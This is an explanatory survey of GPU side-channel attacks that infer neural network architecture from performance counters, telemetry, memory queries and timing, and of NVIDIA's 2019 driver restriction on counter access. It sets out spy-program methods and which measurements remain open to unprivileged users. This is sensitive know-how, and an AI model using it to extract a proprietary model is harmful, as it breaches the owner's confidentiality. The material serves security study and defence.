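# GPU performance counters and profiler telemetry as side channels that reveal model architecture

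## How a neural network runs on a GPU and what can be measured

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a processor that carries out many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but neural networks use the same kind of arithmetic, and most large networks now run on GPUs, usually NVIDIA's. As a network runs, the chip draws power and warms up, its caches fill with data, data moves to and from memory, and each step takes a measurable amount of time. Security researchers call any of these effects a side channel when it reveals something the owner of the computation meant to keep private.

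For a company that sells access to a model, the model's design is private information. In *Rendered Insecure* (2018), Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues reported what they believed were the first general side-channel attacks on GPUs, including one on a neural network. Other groups have since inferred model designs from memory traffic, profiler summaries, power readings and elapsed time. In this literature, the program under attack is called the victim, and the program that takes the measurements is called the spy. What the spy can learn depends first on how the victim uses the hardware.

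### From layers to kernels

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of earlier ones. Anwar, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *InferNet*, define the architecture of a network as its layers, their types and dimensions, and the connections between them. The connections may form a simple chain, or they may include branches and skip connections, which carry a layer's output past its immediate successors. The weights, which are the numbers that the network learns in training, are not part of the architecture. Someone who knows only the architecture can build a network of the same shape but still has to train it. A hyperparameter, here, is any number that fixes part of the architecture, such as the count of layers or the width of one layer. (Many authors, Anwar and colleagues among them, use the word for training settings such as the learning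 rate.)

A programmer defines a network's architecture in a framework, typically PyTorch or TensorFlow. The framework calls NVIDIA's libraries for most of the heavy arithmetic, using cuBLAS to multiply matrices and cuDNN to compute convolutions, the sliding filters used in image models. These libraries launch kernels, which are functions that run on the GPU. Each layer runs as one or more kernels, so a whole network runs as a long sequence of them.

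The GPU divides each kernel into blocks of threads and distributes them over its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do the computing. A Tesla K40, an older data-center card, has 15 SMs, and the newer A100 has 108. Each SM has its own small cache. All SMs share a larger L2 cache, which sits between these small caches and the GPU's main memory. The K40 has 1.5 MB of L2 cache and 12 GB of main memory.

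Libraries such as cuBLAS and cuDNN contain several kernels for the same operation and choose among them by the size of the inputs. According to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, cuBLAS divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles, and a heuristic selects the tile shape from the dimensions of the matrices. The tile shape appears in the kernel's name. For example, `volta_sgemm_128x64_tn` is a matrix multiplication with 128 by 64 tiles. cuDNN also uses different kernels for 3×3 and 5×5 filters. A list of kernel names therefore gives a rough description of the network.

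Anwar and colleagues profiled two models on a Tesla T4, recording ten runs of each. GoogLeNet, an image model, spent 31.87% of its GPU time in a single convolution kernel. RoBERTa, a language model, spent about 45% in two matrix-multiplication kernels, which it called 720 and 240 times, or 72 and 24 times per run. The large version of RoBERTa has 24 layers, and the counts are consistent with a network that performs four large multiplications in each layer, three with the first kernel and one with the second.

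A kernel's name narrows down the size of a layer, but the rest has to be inferred from call counts and durations. NVIDIA lists only eight common tile shapes, so layers of many different sizes must use the same kernel. Anwar and colleagues' own RoBERTa profile supports this. The fastest call to the busier kernel took 81 microseconds and the slowest took 440, a spread that a single layer size would be unlikely to produce. Their conclusion that each unique combination of layer type and size maps to a specific kernel is therefore too strong.

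### Why layer size shows up in measurements

Multiplying an m-by-k matrix by a k-by-n matrix gives m × n results. Each result is a sum of k products, which takes k multiplications and k additions, so the total is 2mnk operations. The GPU also reads both input matrices and writes the output. If the numbers are 16-bit (two bytes each) and each matrix moves between memory and the chip exactly once, the GPU transfers 2(mk + kn + mn) bytes.

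A layer of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part combines information across tokens (words or pieces of words) through several parallel "heads". The feed-forward part widens each token's vector and then narrows it again. The figures below assume a text of 512 tokens and use the dimensions of the large RoBERTa, which has a width of 1,024, a feed-forward inner width of 4,096 and 16 heads of width 64.

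| Step | Matrices multiplied | Operations | Memory traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 512×1024 by 1024×3072 | 3.2 billion | 10.5 MB |
| Attention scores | 512×64 by 64×512, for each of 16 heads | 0.5 billion | 10.5 MB |
| Weighted sum of values | 512×512 by 512×64, for each of 16 heads | 0.5 billion | 10.5 MB |
| Attention output | 512×1024 by 1024×1024 | 1.1 billion | 4.2 MB |
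| Feed-forward, widening | 512×1024 by 1024×4096 | 4.3 billion | 13.6 MB |
| Feed-forward, narrowing | 512×4096 by 4096×1024 | 4.3 billion | 13.6 MB |

The layer needs about 14 billion operations and 63 MB of traffic, and the same pattern repeats 24 times in every run, so the signals are fairly strong.

The two columns also scale differently. Doubling the width of the model quadruples the operations in the attention-output step and triples its traffic. Making the text four times as long at the original width also quadruples the operations, but multiplies the traffic by only two and a half. An observer therefore can't tell a wider model from a longer text by the operation count alone, but can with both numbers. Attacks that use memory traffic work backwards from such differences to recover the dimensions of layers.

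Elapsed time depends on whether arithmetic or memory traffic is the bottleneck. To determine which, NVIDIA compares a multiplication's operations per byte with the ratio the chip can sustain, which is 138.9 for a V100 working from its main memory. The attention-output step above has a ratio of 256, so arithmetic limits its speed. When a model writes its answer one token at a time for a single user, m falls to 1 and the ratio drops below one operation per byte. The time then depends almost entirely on how many bytes of weights the GPU must read.

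A kernel's duration narrows a matrix dimension only to a range of possible sizes, because a GPU computes whole tiles, even where a tile extends past the edge of the matrix. In one of NVIDIA's examples, with a kernel restricted to tiles of 256 by 128, raising the dimension n from 136 to 256 does not change the duration. In another, on an A100, n = 1536 produces 108 tiles, one for each SM. At n = 1544 there are 117 tiles, so the last nine have to run in a second round, and the duration roughly doubles. (If the tile size were not fixed, cuBLAS would reduce such jumps by choosing narrower tiles.) An attacker can narrow the range further because designers rarely choose arbitrary dimensions. NVIDIA recommends multiples of 8 for 16-bit data, and of 64 on the A100, because these run faster, and few such multiples fall within any one range.

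### What each instrument records, and about whom

A performance counter is a hardware register that counts events, such as instructions, memory reads or cache misses. On NVIDIA GPUs, programs read these counters through the CUDA Profiling Tools Interface (CUPTI). CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs. NVIDIA provides CUPTI for developers who build profilers, which record what a program does on the GPU so that programmers can speed it up. NVIDIA's own profilers are nvprof and its successors, Nsight Systems and Nsight Compute.

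Most counter readings cover only the work of the program that takes them. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which uses counters to check whether a kernel has been tampered with, notes that CUPTI can profile only kernels in the profiler's own context, meaning the address space that a program occupies on the GPU. The exceptions include metrics for the PCIe link to the CPU and the NVLink connection between GPUs, which NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for CUPTI class as device-level. Since CUDA 13.1, a tool can check whether any metric's scope is the context or the device. Driver settings, which NVIDIA tightened in 2019, determine who may read counters at all.

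The hardware can also collect only a few counters at a time. NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* explains that Nsight Compute gathers more by running the same kernel repeatedly and restoring the memory contents between passes. An attacker cannot make the victim rerun the kernel, so they must choose a few counters in advance.

Nsight Systems instead samples the state of the whole GPU, by default 10,000 times a second according to NVIDIA's *User Guide*. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What is the lowest level of GPU application that can be monitored* explains that metrics such as the share of active SMs cover the whole device, so they include other applications' activity even when the profiled program is idle. At one sample every 100 microseconds, the longer kernels show up individually and the shorter ones do not. RoBERTa's busier matrix-multiplication kernel averaged 236 microseconds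 in the profile above, long enough for at least two samples, whereas GoogLeNet's main convolution kernel averaged 73 microseconds and can fall between samples.

Kernel traces are the most detailed source of information. CUPTI's Activity API lets a profiling tool record an application's kernels and memory copies as they happen. nvprof can list these in time order or summarize them, giving the number of calls and the total, average, minimum and maximum time for each kernel. The summary loses the sequence of the layers but keeps the kernel names. Nsight Systems can also log the shapes of the matrices that a PyTorch program handles, so they do not need to be inferred. These traces cover only programs run under the profiler, so another user's job on the same GPU does not appear in them. Nsight Compute, for example, starts the application itself and inserts its measurement libraries into the new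 process.

Telemetry means readings for the device as a whole: power, temperature, clock speed, utilization and memory in use. The command-line tool nvidia-smi and DCGM, NVIDIA's monitoring system for data centers, both report them. These readings combine the activity of everyone using the GPU. DCGM samples its profiling metrics once a second by default, and NVIDIA gives the minimum interval as 100 milliseconds, about 1,360 times as long as that average convolution kernel. Averaging over that interval hides individual layers but still shows the overall level of activity. In Anwar and colleagues' runs, GoogLeNet drew 27.9 watts on average and peaked at 31.8, while RoBERTa averaged 34.5 and peaked at 56.6.

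An ordinary program can query how much GPU memory is in use without a profiler. Naghibijouybari and colleagues used a spy program with normal user rights to poll the amount of free GPU memory, and saw when other programs allocated memory and how much they took.

Off-chip memory traffic is the data that moves between the GPU chip and its memory, or between the GPU and the CPU over PCIe. Performance counters report total traffic for the observer's own kernels. An observer has to tap the wires to see which addresses the chip reads and writes, and in what order, and the tap captures all traffic on those wires.

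The remaining measurement is elapsed time, which requires only a clock. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues) found that when a CUDA program times its own kernels on a busy GPU, the result also includes time the GPU spent serving others, though in principle it should cover only the program's own work. The CUDA timing functions have a resolution of half a microsecond.

### How a spy's own readings come to depend on the victim

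The same thing happens with counters, which is why restricting each program to its own counters is not enough to prevent leaks. Suppose a spy repeatedly reads a block of data just large enough to fill the L2 cache. While the spy runs alone, it finds the data in the cache every time. When the victim runs a kernel, that kernel loads its own matrices through the L2 cache and pushes out part of the spy's data. On the next round the spy has to fetch that part from main memory, so its count of cache misses rises. The weight matrix of the attention-output step above takes up 2.1 MB, more than the entire L2 cache of a K40. The counter still counts only the spy's misses, but their number now depends on what the victim did. Competition for memory bandwidth and for the arithmetic units inside an SM has a similar effect, slowing the spy's own kernels when the victim is busy.

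Attackers on ordinary processors often watch individual locations in the cache to see which addresses a victim accessed. Naghibijouybari and colleagues thought this was virtually impossible on a GPU, because thousands of threads share small caches and no one can tell which thread caused a given miss, so they used totals instead. Their view of what attackers can do now looks too pessimistic, since Kim and colleagues cite a series of GPU cache attacks, but totals have been enough for many purposes.

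### Sharing a GPU

This contention arises only when the spy and victim use the same GPU, and its extent depends on how they share it.

By default, NVIDIA cards use time slicing, in which the scheduler gives each program the GPU in turn. Only one context is active during a slice, so the spy and the victim never compute at the same moment. The spy can still find out how long it waited and what state the victim left the caches in.

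Under the Multi-Process Service (MPS), several programs become clients of one server process and share its context. Their kernels run at the same time and compete for SMs, caches and bandwidth. Without MPS, a program that needs only a fraction of the GPU would leave the rest idle during its time slice. MPS has to be switched on, and Naghibijouybari and colleagues assumed that it was for their attack on a neural network.

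Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), available on the A100 and other data-center cards, divides the hardware into partitions. Each partition has its own SMs, its own part of the L2 cache and its own memory, which removes the contention that a cache-miss counter would detect. The partitions still share one power supply and one PCIe link.

NVIDIA's virtualization software lets several virtual machines share one physical GPU as though each had its own. The software may use either time slicing or MIG partitions, so a customer cannot tell from the name "virtual GPU" how much of the hardware they share with other customers.

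The spy program must also run on the same GPU as the victim. Naghibijouybari and colleagues assume that it does, and treat getting it there as a separate problem, which others have studied for cloud servers in general. This is a large assumption, because a provider that rents out only whole GPUs never runs two customers' programs on the same card at once.

### Four observers

Most disagreements about how dangerous these leaks are come down to who is supposed to be looking.

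An unprivileged co-tenant has an account on the same machine as the victim and can run programs there. The co-tenant can time their own kernels, query free memory, often read the device's telemetry, and read their own counters where the driver permits it, but cannot get a trace of the victim's kernels. Naghibijouybari and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both place the spy in this position. It is the most worrying position for a cloud provider because any paying customer may occupy it.

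Someone who has the model's executable can measure it much more easily. Anwar and colleagues assume an attacker who can run the victim's program but has no administrator rights and no knowledge of what is inside. The attacker runs the program under a profiler and reads kernel names and times directly, so the measurement doesn't depend on contention with another user's program. They present this attacker as weaker and more realistic than one who reverse-engineers the program file. The attack does require less skill, but the two attackers have similar access, since both start with a copy of the program and the weights must be in that copy or somewhere it can reach. This kind of attack matters most for software that companies ship to customers in compiled or encrypted form.

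Administrators, such as data center staff, can sample the whole device, run DCGM continuously and lift any restriction on counters. On an ordinary server they hardly need a side channel, because they can read the model from memory or disk. Side channels become useful to them when encryption prevents them from reading the data, or when they want to know what kind of work their customers run without opening their files.

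Someone with physical access to the hardware can also probe the PCIe link or the memory bus, or pick up electromagnetic emissions with an antenna. Anwar and colleagues consider these methods infeasible in typical cloud settings, which is true for customers but not for the cloud provider, who has physical access. Anyone who buys a device containing a model also has this access.

### Naming a model and rebuilding one

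Attacks also differ in whether they identify a known model or reconstruct the victim's architecture. In identification, the simpler design, the attacker records traces of each model in a candidate set of known models and trains a classifier to match a new trace to one of them. If the victim runs a model outside the set, the classifier still wrongly returns one from the set. Reconstruction recovers the layers and hyperparameters one after another, so it can work on a network the attacker has never seen.

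The field's terms blur the difference between identifying a known model and recovering an unknown design. Kim and colleagues call their experiment a model recovery attack, and Anwar and colleagues speak of architecture extraction, but both use a classifier that picks from a list, with 20 models in the first case and 90 in the second. Picking the right model may be all an attacker needs when companies build on well-known public models. If the design is new and secret, the classifier can at most identify the most similar model on its list.

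Accuracy is the share of traces that the classifier labels correctly. Precision and recall are calculated separately for each model. Suppose a test contains 100 traces of ResNet-50, a common image model, and the classifier labels 125 traces as ResNet-50, 80 of them correctly. Its precision for ResNet-50 is 80 out of 125, or 64%, and its recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The F1 score, which Naghibijouybari and colleagues call the F-measure, combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 71% here. It is high only if both precision and recall are high. Authors usually report the average over all models.

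Any such figure should be reported with the chance level. Guessing among 20 equally frequent models is right 5% of the time, so the average F1 of 94.40% that Kim and colleagues report is far above chance. Anwar and colleagues compare their attack with earlier ones that choose among 5 to 20 models, where guessing is right 20% to 5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for a list of 90. A list that includes several close variants of one family is also harder than an equally long list of unrelated models.

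Reconstruction attacks don't choose from a fixed list of architectures and have no simple chance level for comparison, and per-layer accuracy can overstate how well an attack works. If an attack identifies each layer correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it recovers all 50 layers of a 50-layer network in about 8% of attempts.

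## Layer size from a spy program's own counters (2018)

*Rendered Insecure* is mostly about web browsers. Naghibijouybari and colleagues showed that a spy program could use a shared GPU to tell which website a user had opened, follow what the user did there and time the keystrokes in a password box. Only one of their experiments targeted a neural network. Kim and colleagues and others now overstate the result by citing the paper as an attack that recovers neural network models.

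### Why the spy relied on totals

The standard fine-grained cache attack on CPUs is Prime+Probe. A cache is divided into small groups of slots called sets, and each memory address maps to one set. The spy fills a single set rather than the whole cache, then times its next read of that data. A slow read indicates a miss, which narrows down the addresses the victim accessed.

Members of the team had already built fine-grained channels between cooperating GPU programs. The sender creates contention in a regular pattern that the receiver can pick out of the noise. A victim doesn't produce such a pattern on purpose, so Naghibijouybari and colleagues expected noise to drown out the signal. They also pointed out that GPUs don't leak which branch of an if-statement a program takes, information that CPU attackers often use. GPU threads run in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction together,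 so if threads in a group take different branches, the whole group steps through both. The researchers therefore turned to totals that any program could request in 2018: the amount of free memory, the program's own performance counters and elapsed time.

Two members of the team later helped show that Prime+Probe works on a GPU after all. In *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022), a spy program on one GPU of an NVIDIA DGX-1, a server with eight linked GPUs, probed the L2 cache of another. The spy did not have to identify which thread had caused a miss, because the overall pattern of misses was informative enough. In one test, the victim was a small network learning to read handwritten digits, with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output). The spy watched 1,024 cache sets and counted an average of 5,653 misses when the hidden layer had 64 neurons,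 6,846 for 128, 8,744 for 256 and 10,197 for 512.

Eight times as many neurons thus produced only 1.8 times as many misses. Dutta and colleagues worked on a quiet machine and gave no error rate for this test, so it is unclear how often a spy would misjudge a single run. The figure that separates the four sizes is an average over all the sets, so the 2018 team may have lost little by using totals to estimate layer size.

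### The neural network experiment

The victim was the back-propagation program from Rodinia, a collection of GPU benchmarks. According to Rodinia's *Back Propogation* page, the program trains a layered network in two phases. The forward phase passes values from the input layer to the output layer, and the backward phase passes the error back and adjusts the weights. The copy maintained by the LLVM compiler project has 16 neurons in the hidden layer and one in the output layer.

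Naghibijouybari and colleagues varied the input layer from 64 to 65,536 neurons. If they kept the hidden layer at 16, the number of weights between the two layers ranged from 1,024 to about a million, or from 4 KB to 4.2 MB as 32-bit numbers. The smallest network would barely affect the L2 cache of a K40 and the largest would overflow it, so the two should be easy to tell apart.

The researchers confirmed the leaks on three NVIDIA cards of different generations but published results only for a GeForce GTX 745. The spy and the victim ran at the same time through MPS. Some counters are specific to one SM, so the spy kept at least one block of threads on every SM, using what the team had learned earlier about how the GPU assigns blocks. Different groups of the spy's threads put load on the caches, the arithmetic units and main memory, so a single spy kernel could detect contention in several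 places at once.

The spy launched several hundred of these short kernels in a row, enough to span a whole run of the victim, and read its own counters after each one. Each trace consisted of the readings over 100 kernels, and the researchers recorded ten traces for each input size. They cut the traces into segments and reduced each counter's readings to their minimum, maximum, average, slope, standard deviation, skew (how lopsided the values are) and kurtosis (how sharply they peak).

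This produces far more numbers than about 100 traces can support. In *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs*, the journal version of the paper, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2019) explained that they ranked the statistics by information gain, or how much each one reduces uncertainty about the input size, and kept the top 20. The most useful counters recorded main memory reads and writes, cache throughput, L2 misses and issue stalls, which occur when the spy's instructions have to wait for data or for a busy unit.

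The average was a top feature only for memory writes. The other top features were standard deviation, skew and kurtosis, which describe the spread and shape of the distribution of readings. These statistics probably matter because a larger network keeps the victim busy during more of the spy's kernels, which changes the proportion of disturbed readings in the trace.

The researchers compared three simple classifiers. Nearest neighbours gives a new trace the most common label among the three training traces most similar to it. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees by majority vote, and naive Bayes treats each statistic as a separate piece of evidence. They trained each classifier on nine tenths of the traces and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this with a different tenth each time until every trace had been used for testing.

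| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 88.6% | 86.3% | 86.6% |
| Random forest | 87.3% | 85.0% | 85.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 81.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

### One dimension of one small network

Neither version of the paper gives the number of input sizes, which is needed to compare these figures with chance, but the recall column suggests there were eight. With ten runs of every size, average recall equals the share of all runs that the classifier got right, and 86.3%, 85.0% and 80.0% correspond to 69, 68 and 64 correct runs out of 80. Eight sizes would put chance at 12.5%. Doubling the layer size at each step from 64 to 65,536 would give 11 sizes and a chance level of 9.1%, but no whole number of correct runs out of 110 rounds to 85.0%. Eight is still a guess from rounded figures. With either number of sizes, the classifiers did far better than chance.

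If there were 80 runs, the ranking of the classifiers means little, because nearest neighbours beat the random forest by only one run. The true success rate of nearest neighbours could be from about 77% to 92%. The researchers also don't say whether they chose the 20 statistics using only the training traces. If they also used the test traces, the reported success rates are somewhat too high.

The larger problem is that the spy only had to identify one hyperparameter, the size of the input layer, from eight candidates. The number and kinds of layers stayed the same, and so did the hidden width, as far as the description shows. Eight sizes spread between 64 and 65,536 would be about 2.7 times apart on average, and the results don't show whether the spy could tell 1,000 neurons from 1,100. The input layer's size is also usually the least secret part of a network, because the format of the data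 determines it. For example, any fully connected network that reads 28-by-28-pixel images has 784 inputs.

The experiment varied only one dimension, so it could not show how easily a spy might confuse a wide input layer with a wide hidden layer. The website attacks suggest that such confusion could be serious. In 2019, Naghibijouybari and colleagues found that the precision of a classifier trained on full-screen browser windows fell below 10% when the window was a different size. (In 2018 they had reported average accuracies of 82% and 63% for two smaller windows.) They restored F1 to between 92% and 95% by first inferring the window size and then applying a classifier trained for that size, but they had only seven sizes to cover. An attacker targeting a neural network might need separate training data for each combination of depth, layer widths and batch size, and there are soon too many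 combinations to record.

Public descriptions of the result claimed much more than it showed. Ober (2018), in *New attacks on graphics processors endanger user privacy*, a news release from the University of California, Riverside, wrote that the attacker could extract the victim's "secret neural network structure". The 2018 paper also describes the attack as reconstructing the internal structure of a network. In the more careful journal version, the researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and say they believe the same principles extend to arbitrary models, though they did not test this.

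### Who could have mounted the attack

MPS makes the attack less realistic on a cloud server than it first appears. According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, an MPS server by default accepts only programs that run under its own user account, and other users have to wait for their turn on the GPU. On Volta and later cards, an administrator can start MPS in a mode that admits several users but removes the isolation between them. The GTX 745 is older than Volta, so under these rules the spy and the victim must have shared an account. A stranger renting time on the same server could not normally share an MPS server with the victim, unless the provider ran several customers' jobs under one account or had chosen the multi-user mode. Profilers do work under MPS, so a spy that shared the MPS server could still read the counters if the driver allowed it.

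The journal version describes an attack that, at least in principle, does not need MPS. Under ordinary time slicing, Naghibijouybari and colleagues launched many very short spy kernels so that some ran between the victim's kernels. Each switch between programs slowed the next spy kernel, mainly because of the state of the caches and memory, and the spy's readings varied with the parameters of the victim's model. The researchers showed that this signal exists but gave no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how much a spy could learn from it.

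In 2018 any user could run NVIDIA's profiling tools. NVIDIA responded to the disclosure by giving administrators a way to restrict access to the counters, so Kim and colleagues now class the attack among those that need privileged access.

### Limiting the rate and precision of readings

Naghibijouybari and colleagues noted that removing the counters and the free-memory query would stop their attacks, but developers need them to tune their programs. They proposed instead that the driver limit how often a program can take readings, or round the readings so that small changes disappear.

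They tested both by trying to identify websites from the free-memory query. Their spy normally polled free memory about 16,000 times a second and had reached 90.4% precision on 200 popular sites. For the defence tests, they used the 50 most popular sites, where random guessing would be right 2% of the time, and retrained the classifier on the degraded readings, as a real attacker would.

Limiting the spy to two queries a second still left its precision at about 40%. Having the driver round reported memory to steps of 8 MB, much larger than the 128 KB of most allocations that web pages caused, cut precision to about 7%. Combining 4 MB steps with a limit on the query rate cut it to about 4%, twice the chance level.

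A further test helps explain why rate limiting did so poorly. The researchers let two cooperating programs communicate through the same query, one allocating memory to signal a 1 and the other watching for it. Without a limit, the pair could send about 4,000 bits a second. This fell to 98 bits at 100 queries a second and to 2 bits at two queries a second. The limit slows the flow of information, but picking one site out of 50 takes less than six bits and picking one layer size out of eight takes three, so a spy can collect enough in a few seconds even through a very slow channel.

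The researchers believed that similar limits would protect performance counters, but they did not test this, and there are reasons to doubt that the website results carry over. A web page loads once, whereas a network in training repeats nearly the same computation thousands of times, so a spy restricted to two readings a second can take readings for longer. Many counters also add up events over time. A spy that reads such a counter infrequently loses the order of events but still gets the total, which may be enough to estimate a layer's size. Rounding should hinder the spy more, but the spy can compensate by making its own kernels longer. The counters then record more events per kernel, so the same rounding step hides a smaller share of the difference between victims.

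## NVIDIA's restriction on reading performance counters (2019)

NVIDIA's fix gave administrators a driver setting that controls who may read the counters. It did not limit the counters' speed or precision, the two limits that Naghibijouybari and colleagues had proposed.

### The notice and the driver update

NVIDIA (2018) wrote in a notice of 9 November that it had worked with the researchers under coordinated disclosure, in which those who find a flaw tell the vendor privately and give it time to respond. NVIDIA rated the flaw low in severity and promised a new driver. The researchers also informed AMD and Intel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Et Tu, GPU?*, but the flaw's entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, CVE-2018-6260, covers only NVIDIA's driver.

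NIST's *CVE-2018-6260 Detail* (2018), the record in the US National Vulnerability Database, is also narrower than the paper. Its description covers only attacks that use the performance counters and require local access to the machine. It omits the free-memory query, which the same researchers had used to identify websites.

NVIDIA released the new drivers in February 2019, and its *Security Bulletin* (2019), dated 22 February, lists eight flaws. Seven affect only Windows and have severity scores between 6.5 and 8.8, and installing the new driver fixes them. The eighth, CVE-2018-6260, also affects Linux, and NVIDIA told owners that "more action is required" after the installation.

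The extra step was necessary because the update only added an option to restrict access to the counters, so owners who installed it without turning that option on were no better protected than before. In the change notes for Ubuntu's driver package, Milone (2019) described a new parameter "to allow restricting" the counters to administrators. A forum post, *Latest Nvidia Drivers Patch Security Vulnerabilities*, quotes similar instructions from the release notes for Windows driver 419.17.

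NVIDIA later changed the default. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 9. Known Issues*, part of the manual for Linux driver 435.17, only administrators can read the counters unless one of them chooses to "accept the security risk" and give other users access. NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference* gives the same default for Windows. Some older machines never got the change. Ubuntu's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018) lists a fix for the 390 driver series but marks several older series as ignored because no updates were available for them.

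### Why the flaw has two severity scores

NVIDIA scored the flaw 2.2 out of 10, while the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 5.5. Both used version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which computes a score from eight ratings. CIRCL's *CVE-2018-6260* attributes the 5.5 to the NVD, and Ubuntu also lists that score. IBM used NVIDIA's 2.2 in its notice to customers (Foss, *Security Bulletin*).

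| Rating | NVIDIA | National Vulnerability Database |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Local | Local |
| Attack complexity | High | Low |
| Privileges required | Low | Low |
| User interaction | Required | None |
| Scope | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Loss of confidentiality | Low | High |
| Loss of integrity | None | None |
| Loss of availability | None | None |
| Score | 2.2 | 5.5 |

The two vectors differ in their ratings for attack complexity, user interaction and confidentiality. The CVSS formula adds a score for how easy the attack is to a score for the damage it does, then rounds up. NVIDIA's ratings give about 0.8 for ease and 1.4 for damage, and the database's give about 1.8 and 3.6. Raising only the confidentiality rating to High would take NVIDIA's total from 2.2 to 4.4, whereas changing only complexity and user interaction would take it to 3.3. About two thirds of the gap therefore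 comes from the confidentiality rating, which measures how much information the attack exposes.

For neural networks, NVIDIA's confidentiality rating fits the 2018 evidence better than High does. In CVSS, High means that the attacker obtains everything in the affected component, or information whose disclosure does serious harm by itself. In the 2018 neural network experiment, the spy estimated only the size of one input layer. The researchers also collected keystroke timings, which are more sensitive because they can help someone guess a password. Rating attack complexity as High is also reasonable, because the spy had to run on the victim's GPU and, for the neural network experiment, needed MPS.

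The rating for user interaction is harder to defend, because on a server that trains networks day and night, the spy can take measurements without anyone doing anything new. NVIDIA may have been thinking of a person who has to open a web page while the spy is watching.

### The setting on Linux and Windows

On Linux, the driver parameter `NVreg_RestrictProfilingToAdminUsers` controls who can read the counters. A value of 0 gives every user access. A value of 1 limits access to root, the administrator account, and to users with one of two Linux capabilities, which are parts of root's power that an administrator can grant separately. These are `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, which covers many administrative tasks, and, since the R565 driver series, the narrower `CAP_PERFMON`, which is meant for performance monitoring.

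The R610 series added finer control. An administrator can now give individual users or groups any of three permissions:

- `profiler-context` opens the counters for work in the user's own context.
- `profiler-device` also opens metrics for the device as a whole.
- `trace-device` allows hardware tracing across the device.

These permissions apply to every GPU the user can already access, and an administrator can't limit them to one GPU. They take effect only while the older parameter is set to 1, because 0 already gives all users access to the counters. NVIDIA plans to remove the older parameter in a future release.

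The `profiler-context` permission could reopen the leak that prompted the restriction, although it looks like the cautious choice of the three. It covers only a user's own work, but the 2018 spy read only its own counters. An administrator who grants it to users of a shared GPU therefore has to trust them not to spy on one another.

On Windows, an administrator uses the NVIDIA App to choose between the same two policies, access for administrators only or for all users. On NVIDIA's embedded platforms, such as the DRIVE computers for cars and the Tegra chips, a developer needs root access and must also enable support for GPU tools in the system's hardware description, then write the updated description to the device.

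A container packages a program with the software it needs but uses the host's operating system and driver. To profile inside a container, either the host must allow profiling or an administrator must start the container with extra rights. NVIDIA suggests granting `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, which gives the program far more power than it needs to read counters and weakens the barrier between the container and the host.

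For virtual GPUs, the 2019 bulletin refers administrators to the release notes for their hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. NVIDIA's release notes for version 17.0 of its virtual GPU software list as a known issue that CUDA profilers can't gather hardware metrics. This also prevents affected tenants from reading the counters, but it is a shortcoming of the product that a later version may fix.

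NVIDIA's permission instructions contain no separate rule for MIG partitions. Counters should reveal less about a neighbour's program there, because, according to NVIDIA's *Known Issues*, programs in other MIG compute instances don't influence the metrics of the instance being measured.

### What ordinary users can still record

The restriction treats tracing and profiling differently. In NVIDIA's *CUPTI* documentation, tracing means recording when a program launches kernels, copies memory or calls CUDA functions, along with details of each event. Profiling means collecting hardware metrics, which come from the counters.

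With CUDA 10.1, users without administrator rights on a restricted machine could neither trace nor read hardware metrics. CUDA 10.2 restored tracing, and NVIDIA's *6. Limitations* confirms that only the hardware metrics remained restricted. The change applied to what NVIDIA calls desktop platforms, which probably include servers, because NVIDIA's permission instructions contrast the term with embedded systems.

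| Measurement | Ordinary user, default setting |
|---|---|
| Counters for one's own kernels | Blocked |
| Sampling of the whole GPU with Nsight Systems | Blocked |
| Names, order and durations of one's own kernels | Allowed since CUDA 10.2 |
| Free memory, power, temperature and utilization | Outside the restriction |
| Elapsed time | Outside the restriction |

The restriction therefore stops the 2018 spy but not Anwar and colleagues' attacker, who needs kernel names and durations. These are tracing data from the attacker's own process, which the restriction leaves available. NVIDIA overstates the setting's effect in its Windows documentation by describing all developer tools as unavailable to ordinary users.

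The block on whole-GPU sampling matters more to users sharing a card, because without it an ordinary user could watch a neighbour's activity and would not need to create contention. According to a reply in *GPU metrics error*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, only administrators can use this Nsight Systems feature unless the system is specially set up to allow other users.

NVIDIA has since extended the restriction, with the same permission error, to the Hardware Event System in Blackwell-generation GPUs. This system records when kernels start and finish more accurately and with less delay than the older software method. NVIDIA says it can trace several contexts at once on Linux, which may be one reason to protect it. Users without permission should still be able to time their own kernels with the older method, which is accurate enough for many attacks.

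NVIDIA's permission instructions cover the counters and the Hardware Event System, but none of the three new permissions applies to the telemetry that nvidia-smi reports. An administrator who wants to hide that telemetry from other users has to use other means.

### Administrators, operations staff and cloud tenants

Root keeps full access to the counters whatever the setting, as do operations staff who can act as root and monitoring programs that run with root's rights. The restriction was never meant to keep a model secret from the people who run the machine. If a monitoring program copies counter readings to a dashboard, everyone who can open the dashboard can see them, including people who would not have had access through the driver.

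In the cloud, the restriction's effect depends on who controls the driver. A customer who rents a whole virtual machine with its own GPU usually has root access inside it. Kambli's *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users*, a March 2026 help page from the cloud provider Crusoe, explains that the counters are closed by default and tells customers how to change the driver's configuration themselves. A customer of another provider, Lambda, reported in the forum thread *Running Nvidia NSight* that the command-line profiler worked with administrator rights.

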